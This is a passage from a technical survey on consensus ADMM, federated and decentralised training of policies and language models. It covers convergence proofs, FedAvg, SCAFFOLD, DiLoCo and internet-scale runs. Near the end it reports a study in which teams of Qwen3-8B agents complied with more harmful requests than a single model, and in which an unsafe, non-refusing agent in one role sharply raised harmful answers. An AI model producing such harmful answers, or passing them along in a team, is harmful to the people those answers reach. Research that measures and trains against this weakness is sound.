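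The five benchmarks were a cart with one pole, a cart with two poles, a simplified helicopter, and systems with one and two masses on springs. Each benchmark had 150 tasks with different physical properties, such as the mass of the cart. Ten processors worked on 15 tasks each. The baselines were ordinary policy-gradient learning on each task, PG-ELLA and GO-MTL. The last two are centralised methods that also learn a shared basis, and PG-ELLA takes the tasks one at a time.

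El Bsat and colleagues' method had the lowest average cost over 200 iterations on all five benchmarks. It took about 9 seconds on fifty helicopter tasks, compared with 200 seconds for PG-ELLA and over 4,000 for GO-MTL. The method ran on ten processors, which could explain at most a tenfold speed-up, so some of the gain must come from the algorithm. After training on 149 helicopter tasks, it also learned a new one faster than the baselines did.

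These were small problems with simple controllers. To match PG-ELLA, the experiments also used a quadratic approximation of the reinforcement-learning objective around a solution for each task, which suits ADMM. The results are therefore weak evidence about deep networks.

### Shared and private parts in newer designs

*Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (Wang, Yang and Su, 2026) uses nearly the same factorisation for the critic. Each agent estimates future reward with a shared matrix B and its own short vector of coefficients, and a server averages only the copies of B. In a neural-network version, the agents share the lower layers, or trunk, and keep their own output layers, or heads. The test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the same command produced different movements in different agents' environments. The split design did better than PPO on a single agent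 and PPO with all weights averaged. A new agent could then reuse the trunk and train only a new head.

Beikmohammadi and colleagues make the agents agree on a starting point θ. Each agent then takes one gradient step of size α on its own task, and training maximises the average return after that step:

(1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢ(θ + α∇Jᵢ(θ)).

The best starting point generally differs from the best common policy. In the two-agent example with a step of 0.2, the best common value is 3, but the best starting point is 1.71 because agent 2's cost is steeper, so agent 2 moves further in one step. From 1.71, the agents move to 1.37 and 3.09, for a total cost of 2.19. From 3, they would move to 2.4 and 3.6, for a total of 3.12. Accounting for this step requires second derivatives, which are noisy and resource-intensive to estimate in reinforcement learning. On navigation tasks, agents that had not taken part in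 training adapted with about a tenth of the experience that independent training needed.

*Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* replaces the price on disagreement with a budget. Its method, DiCo, adds a private output to a shared one:

πᵢ(o) = shared(o) + (target / measured difference) × privateᵢ(o).

The difference between policies is the average distance between the agents' outputs on the same observations. If the private outputs differ by 2 on average and the target difference is 0.5, the method multiplies the private outputs by 0.25. A target of 0 gives parameter sharing.

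In a task where two agents had to reach different goals, a target difference of 0 between their policies made them stop halfway between the goals. With a larger target, their policies differed mostly in the area between the goals, where they needed to move in opposite directions. The target can also force agents to differ more than they otherwise would. Two chasers in a game of tag, trained without a target, reached a difference of 0.3 and ran after their opponent. A target of 0.6 nearly doubled their reward, and they learned to mark the opponent and cut off its escape.

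How much policies should differ depends on the task. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Jerath, 2026) adjusts the target difference during training. Its method, ADiCo, moves the target slightly up and down in a regular wave and shifts the centre of the wave in whichever direction raises the return. For three agents, the target settled at about 1.2 to 1.3 with three goals, 0.8 with two, and near zero with one. One ADiCo run matched the reward of the best of nine fixed targets, each of which needed its own run. In a task where the agents balanced a heavy ball on a platform, unrestricted policies drifted apart and performance collapsed, while ADiCo kept the difference low. The method may still settle on a target that is only locally best, and the return also changes for reasons unrelated to the target.

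The part of the policy that each agent keeps private can be very small. Kim and colleagues write each weight matrix as U·diag(s)·V, where the numbers in s scale the matrix's components. All agents share U, V and s, and each agent has its own mask on part of s. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has about 131,000 shared numbers and at most 256 private ones per agent. With 1,024 agents, the masks took up 15% of the model's memory, compared with 99.9% for a method that masks individual weights.

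Another approach freezes the shared network and trains LoRA adapters, which are pairs of small matrices added to it. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to adapt one robot policy to different tasks, with 20 to 160 times fewer trainable weights than full retraining. *NeuroMAS* (2026) gives each language-model agent its own adapter on a common frozen model. The agents then have no shared weights to reconcile during training, but their experience does not improve the common model.

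DiCo, ADiCo and the method of Kim and colleagues all train centrally, so their results don't show how well agents could agree on the shared part over a network. With DiCo, the agents would also have to exchange their private outputs on a common set of observations to measure how much their policies differ.

### Choosing between them

A hard constraint makes sense when engineers need a single policy, or when the agents are interchangeable and their observations determine what each should do. It is a poor choice when agents often receive the same input but should act differently.

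A soft penalty suits related tasks where each agent has limited experience and nobody knows in advance which behaviour the tasks share. Engineers have to choose its weight to suit the scale of the reward. If the agents will use their own policies, the weight should fall as they gather data. If the shared policy is the goal, Teh and colleagues suggest raising the weight during training.

A partial constraint works best when the designers can identify what the agents have in common, such as image processing or the physics of a robot's body. It also reduces communication, because agents exchange only the shared part of their policies. Each agent trains the private part on its own experience alone, so that part should be small if data are scarce.

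A practical first test is to train one fully shared policy and a set of fully separate ones. If the shared policy performs better, there is little reason to add a private component for each agent. If the separate policies learn more slowly but perform better in the end, that suggests a soft or partial constraint could combine the early speed of sharing with the better final result of separate training.

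## What do the convergence proofs guarantee for neural-network policies?

When the agents' costs are convex, ADMM provably finds the best common value. The cost of a neural-network policy is not convex, and the theorems that still apply guarantee only that the copies will agree at a point where the total cost is flat. A policy at such a point can be bad. Most of these theorems also assume a fixed source of data, whereas in reinforcement learning the data change as the policy does.

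### Convex costs

Wei and Ozdaglar (2013), in *On the O(1/k) Convergence of Asynchronous Distributed Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, studied agents with no common clock. Each iteration activates a random set of constraints, such as the links between pairs of robots, and only the agents they involve update. If the costs are convex, the Lagrangian has a saddle point and every constraint has a nonzero chance of selection, the agents' copies converge to an optimal solution with probability 1.

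If the variables also stay within bounded sets, the expected error in the total cost after k iterations is at most a constant divided by k. Reducing this bound tenfold takes about ten times as many iterations. Older subgradient methods, whose bound shrinks as 1/√k, need a hundred times as many. The 1/k rate also holds for disagreement, but only for its average over random runs, where opposite errors can cancel.

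The rate applies to the average of all the values so far, which can be much further from the optimum than the latest one. In the earlier two-agent example, ordinary ADMM halves the error in z every round. After ten rounds z is 0.003 from the optimum, but the average of its ten values is 0.3 away.

Yu and colleagues prove a faster rate for DiNNO under stronger assumptions. Each robot's cost must be strongly convex, meaning its curvature never falls below some positive number, and smooth, meaning its slope changes by at most a constant L per unit of distance. The error then shrinks by at least a constant factor every round (linear convergence). The proof assumes that every local step is an exact minimisation using all of the robot's data, whereas in practice DiNNO takes only a few steps on small random batches.

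The cost of a neural-network policy isn't convex. At the midpoint between two equally good settings of the weights, a convex cost is no higher than at the settings themselves. But in the earlier example of the two-weight policy σ(v·tanh(ws)), the midpoint between two equally good settings was (0, 0), where the cost is higher because the policy ignores the state. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not carry over to deep learning.

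### Without convexity

*Convergence Analysis of Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (Hong, Luo and Razaviyayn, 2014) proved the main result for consensus ADMM with non-convex costs. If each cost is smooth, the total cost is bounded below and ρ is large enough, the copies approach agreement. Any point they settle on is stationary, which means that the gradients of the agents' costs sum to zero there. A stationary point can be a minimum, but it can also be a maximum or a saddle point, where the cost falls in some directions and rises in others.

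The proof tracks the augmented Lagrangian, the total cost plus the terms for disagreement. In their version the central step comes first, followed by the local and dual steps, so each dual variable yᵢ always equals minus the slope of fᵢ at agent i's copy. The argument then has four steps:

1. A local step that moves agent i's copy by a distance d lowers the augmented Lagrangian by at least γd²/2, where γ is the smallest curvature of the local problem, including the penalty. The central step never raises it.
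2. The dual step raises it by the squared change in yᵢ, divided by ρ. Since yᵢ is minus a slope, it changes by at most Ld, so the rise is at most L²d²/ρ.
3. The total therefore falls every round if ργ > 2L².
4. If ρ is also at least L, the total cannot fall below the lower limit on the cost, so the movements must shrink to zero. The dual variables then stop changing, and since disagreement is what changes them, the disagreement must vanish too.

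If the curvature of a cost can be anywhere between −L and L, then γ = ρ − L and the condition becomes ρ > 2L. For a neural network, L is usually unknown, and it may not exist because many networks use ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the input crosses zero.

Hong and colleagues also prove a convergence rate, but only for the basic version, in which every agent updates in every round. The squared slope plus the squared disagreement falls below any target ε within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε. The convergence result also covers agents that update in random order, or in any order in which every agent updates at least once within a fixed number of rounds.

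### Two good answers with a bad average

Suppose two agents have the same cost,

f₁(x) = f₂(x) = (x² − 1)².

The function (x² − 1)² is zero at x = −1 and x = +1 and rises to a peak of 1 between them, at x = 0. Starting from z = 0 with no dual variables, each agent minimises (x² − 1)² + (ρ/2)x², which has slope x(4x² − 4 + ρ). For ρ below 4 there are two equally good minima, x = ±√(1 − ρ/4), and for ρ of 4 or more the only minimum is x = 0.

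With ρ = 1, the two answers are 0.87 and −0.87. If the agents choose opposite ones, the central step gives z = 0, the worst point between the optima. The dual variables then push each agent towards the other side, and the two of them swap places. If each agent finds the best answer to its local problem in every round, this continues indefinitely:

| Round | x₁ | x₂ | z | u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
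| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 2 | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.89 | −0.89 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 4 | −0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.21 |

The copies never agree, and the shared value never leaves 0. The theorem does not apply here because ρ is too small. Between −1 and 1, the curvature of the cost ranges from −4 to 8, so L = 8 and γ = ρ − 4. The condition ργ > 2L² therefore requires ρ to be above about 13.5.

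With ρ = 14, both agents stay at 0 from the first round. They agree, the slopes sum to zero, and both ADMM residuals are zero, so the usual stopping rule would end training immediately. The total cost at 0 is 2, but it would be 0 if both agents were at −1 or both were at +1.

Exact balance of this kind is unlikely in practice. If z starts at 0.1 instead, both copies move in the same direction, and z reaches 0.14, 0.19 and 0.26 in the first three rounds and 0.89 after ten. Noise in training can push z off balance in this way, but the escape can be slow. Starting from 0.001, z takes about 14 rounds to reach 0.1, and someone watching only the residuals might conclude that training had finished. Noise does not help if the average lies in a poor local minimum instead of on a peak.

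If one driving policy has learned to avoid an obstacle by swerving left and another by swerving right, a central step that averages their steering angles produces a shared policy that drives straight into it. Averaging the probabilities of discrete actions would do less harm here, because a policy that picks left or right at random still misses the obstacle. But a single normal distribution over steering angles cannot represent two separate choices.

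The two-weight policy has the same problem. At (0, 0) it ignores the state, and changing either weight alone has no effect. The slope of its cost is therefore zero in both weights whatever the reward, so (0, 0) is a stationary point and the theorem allows the copies to agree on it.

A small primal residual is therefore not evidence that the policy is good. A better check is to run the shared policy and measure its return. Montgomery and Levine use this kind of check in guided policy search. Their "global" rule reduces the step size when the network performs worse than predicted.

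### Noisy gradients and rough local steps

Hong and colleagues' main theorem assumes exact local minimisation, which is impractical for a neural network. They also analyse a version that needs less computation, in which each agent takes a single gradient step from z. When every agent updates every round, their conditions require ρ to exceed about 7.8L, roughly four times the 2L needed for exact minimisation. A larger ρ makes each step smaller and slows progress. The gradients must still be noise-free.

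Harwood (2019), in *Analysis of the alternating direction method of multipliers for nonconvex problems*, considers agents that find only a local solution to each local problem, which is the most that ordinary training can be expected to achieve. The method is still guaranteed to converge if it starts close enough to a solution.

Recent theorems also allow noisy gradients. *Preconditioned Inexact Stochastic ADMM for Deep Model* (2025) combines them with approximate local steps and a separate scaling for each weight, similar to Adam's. Its guarantee requires only that the gradients change at a limited rate, so the agents' data can differ widely.

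*Heterogeneous Stochastic Momentum ADMM for Distributed Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence rate for agents that communicate only with their neighbours. In each iteration, an agent takes one small step using a small batch of data and sends its weights once. It calculates the gradient on the same new data at both its old and new weights, then uses the difference to update a running estimate of the gradient. Much of the noise cancels because it affects both gradients in the same way. The penalty weight grows with the cube root of the number of iterations.

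After K iterations, the smallest squared measure of slope and disagreement so far is at most about K^(−2/3), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Reducing this bound tenfold takes about 32 times as many iterations, compared with ten times as many in Hong and colleagues' noise-free theorem. Zhang and colleagues note that no method using only noisy gradients can achieve a better rate on problems of this type. Their method beat three earlier ones on two classification tasks with eight agents, but they did not test it on policies.

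Agents may also work at different speeds. *Windowed and Quantized Group-Based ADMM for Distributed Optimization in Heterogeneous Edge Networks* (2026) describes earlier work by Chang and colleagues on asynchronous ADMM with non-convex costs, where the conditions for convergence depend on the longest delay in the network.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent draws its data from a fixed distribution. But a robot's data come from its own behaviour, so each policy update changes the data it collects next.

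This is manageable when agents practise separately. An arm's expected cost on its own door is still a fixed function of its policy's weights. If the arm makes new attempts after every update, REINFORCE estimates the slope of that function without systematic error, as the theorems for noisy gradients require. Practical methods depart from this. For example, PPO takes many steps on the same batch of attempts, and a critic's errors bias the estimated slope. Zhang and colleagues' noise reduction would also need changes, because new attempts come from the new policy. Using them to estimate the slope at the old weights requires reweighting each attempt by how much more or less likely the old policy was to produce it.

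A shared environment causes a more basic problem, because the proof by Hong and colleagues requires the same quantity to fall in every round. If a teammate is also learning, agent i's cost can rise between rounds even though agent i has not changed, so that quantity may not fall. In the earlier game where the reward is the product of two random numbers, each agent made a change that would have helped on its own, but the two changes together made the team worse off.

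The button game has the same shape as the example with two optima. If both agents follow one policy that presses left with probability p, the expected reward is 1 − 2p + 2p², which is highest at p = 0 and p = 1 and lowest at p = 1/2. Suppose agent 1 has learned to press left 90% of the time and agent 2 only 10%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 50%, which raises the expected reward from 0.18 to 0.5, the lowest value for any shared policy. The agents now agree completely, but the gradient is zero because neither can improve the reward by changing its own policy alone.

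Li and He keep the objective from moving during each policy update by reusing experience from the old joint policy in all of that update's ADMM iterations. They also replace the problem with a convex approximation, since Wei and Ozdaglar's theorem covers only convex problems. The theorem then shows that the agents would solve each approximate problem if they ran enough iterations, but not that the sequence of updates leads to a good team policy.

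Li and He cite Wei and Ozdaglar's 1/k rate for any closed convex sets, but the proof covers only bounded sets, and Li and He place no bound on their auxiliary variables. This gap is probably easy to close, because the KL divergence limit already restricts how far the approximate log-ratios can move. Convergence without a rate does not require bounded sets.

### Proofs about policies

Montgomery and Levine's guarantee that the network improves in every round holds only with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and an exact, convex supervised step. Earlier forms of guided policy search, including the one based on Bregman ADMM, guarantee results only at the end of training, once the constraint holds exactly. Robots usually train for only a few rounds, so those guarantees may never apply.

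For general dynamics and neural networks, Montgomery and Levine bound how much worse the network can be than the controller it imitates. Let εₜ be the largest KL divergence between the two at step t, over all states. The network's expected total cost exceeds the controller's by at most

Σₜ √(2εₜ) · (mₜ + 2Qₜ),

where mₜ is the highest possible cost at step t and Qₜ is the highest possible total cost from step t to the end. The factor Qₜ reflects the fact that an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

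For a movement of 100 steps, each costing between 0 and 1, with εₜ at 0.0001 throughout, the bound allows the network's total cost to exceed the controller's by 144, although no movement can cost more than 100. To reduce the bound to 10, the divergence would have to stay below about 0.0000005 in every state. Montgomery and Levine call the bound very loose and report that optimising it directly made learning very slow. They use it only as a guide for adjusting the step size. Their algorithm also limits the average divergence over visited states, not the largest one.

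The theorem by Chen and colleagues covers agents that learn in a shared environment and average both their critics and their policies. With probability 1, all the critics converge to one set of weights, and all the policies converge to another, which is a stationary point of the update.

The proof handles nonstationarity by requiring the policies to learn more slowly than the critics. Both step sizes shrink towards zero, but the policy's shrinks faster, so the other agents' policies eventually become almost constant relative to a critic's updates. The critics can then evaluate the current team policy before it changes much.

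The policies can be neural networks, but the critics must be linear, estimating value as a weighted sum of fixed features. The number of states and actions must be finite, and every agent must see the full state. Chen and colleagues also assume, without proving it, that the weights of both the critics and the policies stay bounded. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and they describe finding one as an open problem. In a small test game, averaging the policies as well as the critics sped up convergence slightly.

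Even when all the assumptions hold, the final policy may not be a good one. A linear critic's estimates of action values can be wrong, so the estimated slope may be zero where the true slope is not. Even with accurate estimates, the coin-flipping policy in the button game is still a stationary point. Chen and colleagues' practical algorithm uses neural-network critics, partial observations and infrequent averaging, so the theorem does not cover their main experiments.

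## Do large distributed training runs use these methods?

Large distributed runs impose the equality constraint but rarely use ADMM. Typically each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, a central step averages the copies, and every site restarts from the average. The sites keep no dual variables. Most of these runs train models on a fixed dataset, such as text. Large reinforcement-learning systems more often have one central learner and distribute only the collection of experience.

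### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed this pattern for mobile phones, whose photos and typed text are useful for training but often too private or too large to upload. Their algorithm, FedAvg, repeats three steps:

1. A server picks a random fraction of the phones and sends them the current weights.
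2. Each phone makes one or more passes over its own data, taking a gradient step on each small batch.
3. The phones return their new weights. The server averages them, giving more weight to phones with more training examples.

If each phone takes a single step on all its data, averaging their models gives the same result as one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. With extra local steps, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than synchronised gradient descent across five network designs and four datasets. McMahan and colleagues wanted fewer rounds because they expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte a second or less, and to take part only a few times a day, while charging on wi-fi.

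*FedADMM-InSa* (2024) writes the federated problem in the standard consensus form, with the server's weights as the consensus variable. FedAvg keeps ADMM's local copies and central average but drops the dual step and the quadratic penalty. Without the penalty, only the number of local steps limits how far a copy can stray. FedAvg therefore has the bias shown earlier, which took the two-agent example to 2.39 instead of 3.

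Averaging the weights of neural networks can also destroy what they have learned, as in the earlier example of two equivalent networks with opposite weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. When the two networks started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they started from the same random weights, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. FedAvg also benefits from a shared starting point, because every phone starts each round from the server's weights.

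Google later used federated learning to train word-prediction models for its phone keyboard, Gboard. Typing suits the method because the next word a user types is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data. The updates can still leak information. In an example from McMahan and colleagues, a model has a separate input for each word, and the non-zero entries of a phone's gradient identify exactly the words its owner typed.

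They considered the consensus algorithms of the time a poor fit for very large numbers of devices with slow connections. Dual variables have a further drawback in this setting, since each one starts at zero and helps only when its device returns for another round. If a server draws a few hundred phones at a time from millions, most phones return rarely, so their dual variables are still zero or out of date.

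### Putting the correction back

Several methods restore a memory for each device. SCAFFOLD, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in 2020, has each device follow

own slope − cᵢ + c

in its local steps. Here cᵢ is an estimate of the device's own slope from the last round, and c is the average of these estimates. At the joint optimum c is zero and the device's slope equals cᵢ, so the device stays where it is. The table applies this to the two-agent example, starting from zero with ten local steps of size 0.1 in each round. Each cᵢ starts at zero and afterwards equals the agent's slope at the shared value that began the previous round.

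| Round | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 3.29 |
| 3 | 2.38 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 2.39 | 3.00 |
| limit | 2.39 | 3 |

Devices have to send their slope estimates as well as their weights, which doubles the messages, as in gradient tracking.

FedDyn (Acar et al., 2021) and the FedADMM methods keep ADMM's penalty and dual variables. A device can work out its own dual variable from its weights and the server's, so these methods need not send more data than FedAvg. *Federated ADMM from Bayesian Duality* (2025) points out that the dual variables, unlike the weights, belong to the space of gradients. This is why they do the same job as SCAFFOLD's cᵢ. After an exact local step and a dual step, a device's dual variable yᵢ is close to minus its gradient.

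The gain can be large when the data are uneven. *FedADMM* (2022) reports needing up to 87% fewer rounds than its baselines to reach a set accuracy, with the same communication per round as FedAvg, and the advantage grew with the size of the system. Its convergence proof covers non-convex objectives without limiting how much the devices' data differ or how many take part in each round. A different algorithm with the same name, from Wang, Marella and Anderson's *FedADMM* (2022), also lets devices miss rounds, and it allows non-smooth penalties, such as the absolute size of the weights.

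### DiLoCo and training across data centres

DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same pattern to language models. Each of M sites takes H steps on its own part of the data with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The method then averages the sites' changes,

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ),

where θ is the shared starting point and θₘ is site m's result, and treats Δ as if it were a gradient. A second optimiser uses Δ to move θ. If that optimiser takes a plain step of size 1, the result is the average of the copies, as in FedAvg. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) recounts that Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement, gave much better models than plain averaging.

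Momentum keeps information from earlier rounds, but it does not replace the dual variables. It records the sites' average movement, which is the same for all of them, whereas each site's dual variable records that site's own disagreement. The shared weights settle only when Δ is zero, as in FedAvg. With gradient steps in the two-agent example, the weights would still settle at 2.39, though momentum would change the path they took.

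This matters little for training on text. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that DiLoCo's workers optimise the same objective on separate parts of one dataset. If each part is a large random sample, each worker's slope is close to zero at the joint optimum, and so are ADMM's dual variables there. This does not hold for phones, because one person's messages are not a random sample of everyone's.

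Some loss of quality remains, and it grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If that trend holds, training across 10,000 sites would need about six times the computation of a single cluster to match its quality.

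Averaging less often can also make the model's predictions worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With two machines, perplexity was 34.1 when they synchronised at every step, 35.4 for DiLoCo with 128 local steps, and 36.4 for DiLoCo with 512. Going from 128 to 512 steps cut DiLoCo's traffic from 94 to 24 gigabytes. With four machines, DiLoCo with 128 steps scored 33.3, compared with 34.1 for ordinary training, so gaps of about one point may be partly noise.

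The Google DeepMind team's later method, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets sites train without waiting for one another. It divides the weights into 24 pieces, and at each step the sites send one piece in the background to a central computer. That computer updates the piece using the copies that have arrived, counting more heavily those from sites that have processed more text.

In a test with eight groups of chips running at different speeds, accuracy was lower when the central computer updated as soon as one group reported. It averaged 51.4% on text benchmarks and 25.7% on image benchmarks, compared with 54.4% and 37.6% when the computer waited for all eight. But waiting for all eight left the chips idle 16% of the time. Waiting only for a short grace period, which fitted into time when the network would otherwise have been unused, gave 55.3% and 37.0% with no idle time.

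On a model with 5 billion weights, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups scored 69.8% on text and 58.8% on images, against 70.1% and 58.7% for ordinary training. It also loses less time to hardware failures, because a failure stops only one group. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, it spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue with fewer chips.

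*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

### Training over the public internet

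Other groups have trained language models on machines that belong to many owners. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run on record by early 2026. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight high-end GPUs, trained a 72-billion-weight model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Each participant took 30 local steps and then sent a heavily compressed version of its change in weights.

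The compression keeps only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096. Each change takes 2 bits for its size and 12 bits for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. This shrinks the full set of changes from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each participant also stores what it did not send and adds most of it to its next message. This memory corrects for compression but not for differences between participants' data, so it is not a dual variable.

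Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run, trained a 10-billion-weight model with DiLoCo on up to 14 machines. It averaged only every 100 steps, but communication still took about 8.3 minutes for every 38 minutes of computing.

Anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run, so the central step had to guard against bad contributions. A validator checked how much each submission reduced the model's loss on small samples of text, then chose which ones to average. In a typical round, a mean of 24.4 participants submitted changes and 16.9 had theirs included. The system also rescaled unusually large changes so that no single participant could dominate.

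The finished model, Covenant-72B, answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B 84.3%. The two models were trained on different data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training method. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so matching it does not put a model near the current frontier.

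Pluralis-8B is a better test of the drawbacks of distributed training, because its developers compared it with a centralised reference run. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained the model's 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The 330 machines mostly had consumer graphics cards, and they joined and left throughout the run. The system split the layers into seven stages, so no machine held the whole model. Machines working on the same stage averaged a small fraction of their weights at a time, in the background.

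The loss stayed close to the reference run's, and the system processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a data centre baseline. In smaller tests with about a billion weights, training tolerated a tenfold difference in speed between machines. Training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and recovered once the system removed the failing ones.

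In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B, a later run, took about 5 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate of six per weight per token, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs.

Companies with the largest budgets can avoid local updates by building fast links between sites. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings and combined the gradients at every step. NVIDIA tested a similar approach with a 340-billion-weight model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI also estimated that the network for a hypothetical run at 23 sites along 4,800 km of optical fibre would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building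 the data centres. Synchronising at every step keeps the copies identical, so the consensus constraint always holds and no correction is necessary.

### Federated policy gradients

Federated reinforcement learning applies the same pattern to policies. Each agent runs the shared policy in its own copy of the environment, and a server combines what the agents learn. If the agents send a gradient after every batch of experience, the server takes the same step as a central learner with all the data. If they make several local updates first, the result is biased, as in FedAvg. The agents also begin to collect different kinds of experience, because their policies now differ.

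ADMM has a more specific use in the natural policy gradient, which, like TRPO, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's behaviour. The update direction x solves Hx = g, where g is the ordinary gradient and H, the Fisher matrix, describes how changes in the weights alter the action probabilities. For a group of agents, H and g are sums of the agents' own Hᵢ and gᵢ. Sending each Hᵢ to a server takes a lot of bandwidth. A policy with 19,000 weights, about the size of the networks in the pursuit game, has a Fisher matrix with about 180 million distinct entries.

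But the direction is also the x that minimises

Σᵢ (½ xᵀHᵢx − gᵢ·x),

and this is a consensus problem. *Improved Communication Efficiency in Federated Natural Policy Gradient via ADMM-based Gradient Updates* (2023) applies ADMM to the update in this setting. Each agent keeps its own copy of the direction and sends a vector with one number per weight. For the 19,000-weight policy, that makes each message about 9,500 times smaller than the matrix. If ADMM takes 20 rounds to find a good direction, the saving is still about 475-fold.

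The two-agent example has this form, with H₁ = 1, g₁ = 0, H₂ = 3 and g₂ = 12, so averaging the agents' separate directions would again give 2 instead of 3. The problem is convex because a Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so Boyd and colleagues' theorem applies to each update, but not to training as a whole.

This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty with consensus on policies. The agents agree on a direction and all apply it to the same policy, so their policies never differ. Agents could also avoid sending the matrices without using ADMM. The conjugate gradient method, which TRPO commonly uses, needs only the product of H with a vector in each iteration. Each agent could calculate its own product and send that, which also takes one number per weight.

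### Reinforcement learning of language models

Developers who spread reinforcement learning of language models over many locations have so far distributed the collection of experience and kept one learner. The largest example that Epoch AI found in 2025 was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines used a 32-billion-weight model to attempt problems, and a separate group of machines updated the model from the scored attempts. Because only one copy was trained, the method needed no averaging or dual variables.

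Message sizes favour this design. An attempt 10,000 tokens long takes up about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token, while the weights take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending attempts to the learner is therefore quick, and sending new weights back is the slow part. In this kind of asynchronous training, the machines can keep writing attempts while the new weights download, using a version of the model that is often two to five updates old.

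Most of the work is also easy to distribute. In INTELLECT-2, the machines generating attempts used about four times as much computing power as those training the model, partly because the system discarded groups of attempts that gave no training signal. The 16-robot and 96-robot fleets described earlier split the work the same way. Prime Intellect ran the reinforcement learning for INTELLECT-3, its larger successor, in a centralised setting.

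## Does consensus training work for teams of language-model agents?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) believe their method, presented in *Train Locally, Learn Together*, is the first to train a team of language-model agents by consensus ADMM. (They are a different group from Chen, Li and Zhang, who proved the theorem on homogeneous games.) Teams trained with the method performed about as well as teams trained centrally on the same data. However, the tests were small, and the theory of ADMM does not fully explain why the dual variables helped so much.

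### The teams

All the agents run Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, and differ only in their instructions. In the chain, a Solver answers the question, a Verifier looks for errors, a Corrector repairs them and a Decider gives the final answer. In the hierarchy, three Analyzers work on the question separately and a Synthesizer compares their analyses and decides.

Chen and colleagues chose safety as their main test because a team of safe models can be less safe than one of them alone. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, a single Qwen3-8B complied with 59% of the requests, the chain with 82% and the hierarchy with 87%. The gap was smaller on HarmBench, where a classifier judges whether the final answer is actually harmful. The single model gave 27 harmful answers to 159 requests, the chain 28 and the hierarchy 31.

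They then replaced one agent with a version of the same model that does not refuse harmful requests. In the chain, an unsafe Solver raised the number of harmful answers on HarmBench from 28 to 68, while an unsafe agent in any other role raised it to between 30 and 33. In the hierarchy, an unsafe Synthesizer raised it from 31 to 84, and a single unsafe Analyzer raised it to between 36 and 43. The training experiments put the unsafe agent in the most harmful position in each team (Solver or Synthesizer).

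### How one role's objective depends on another's

Let θ₁ be the Solver's trainable weights and θ₂ the Verifier's. The Verifier reads the Solver's message, so its chance of earning a reward depends on both sets of weights, and its objective is f₂(θ₁, θ₂). The Corrector's objective is f₃(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃), and so on down the chain. The agents in the button game were coupled in the same way, but through button presses instead of messages.

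Chen and colleagues use much the same approach as the power-grid method, in which every agent keeps a copy of the whole team's policy. Here, each agent keeps a copy of only its own weights and those of every agent before it, and all copies of the same role's weights must be equal. Each objective then depends only on copies that one agent holds, so the sum is separable again and ADMM applies.

The training procedure is simpler than this formulation. An agent treats the messages it receives as fixed text and trains only its own weights.

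### One round of training

Each agent trains a LoRA adapter and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. A round has four steps:

1. The team answers each query up to eight times, using the current consensus weights.
2. Each agent takes 16 gradient steps on a preference loss and the ADMM penalty for moving away from its target, z − uᵢ.
3. The agents average xᵢ + uᵢ to obtain the new z.
4. Each agent updates its dual variable uᵢ.

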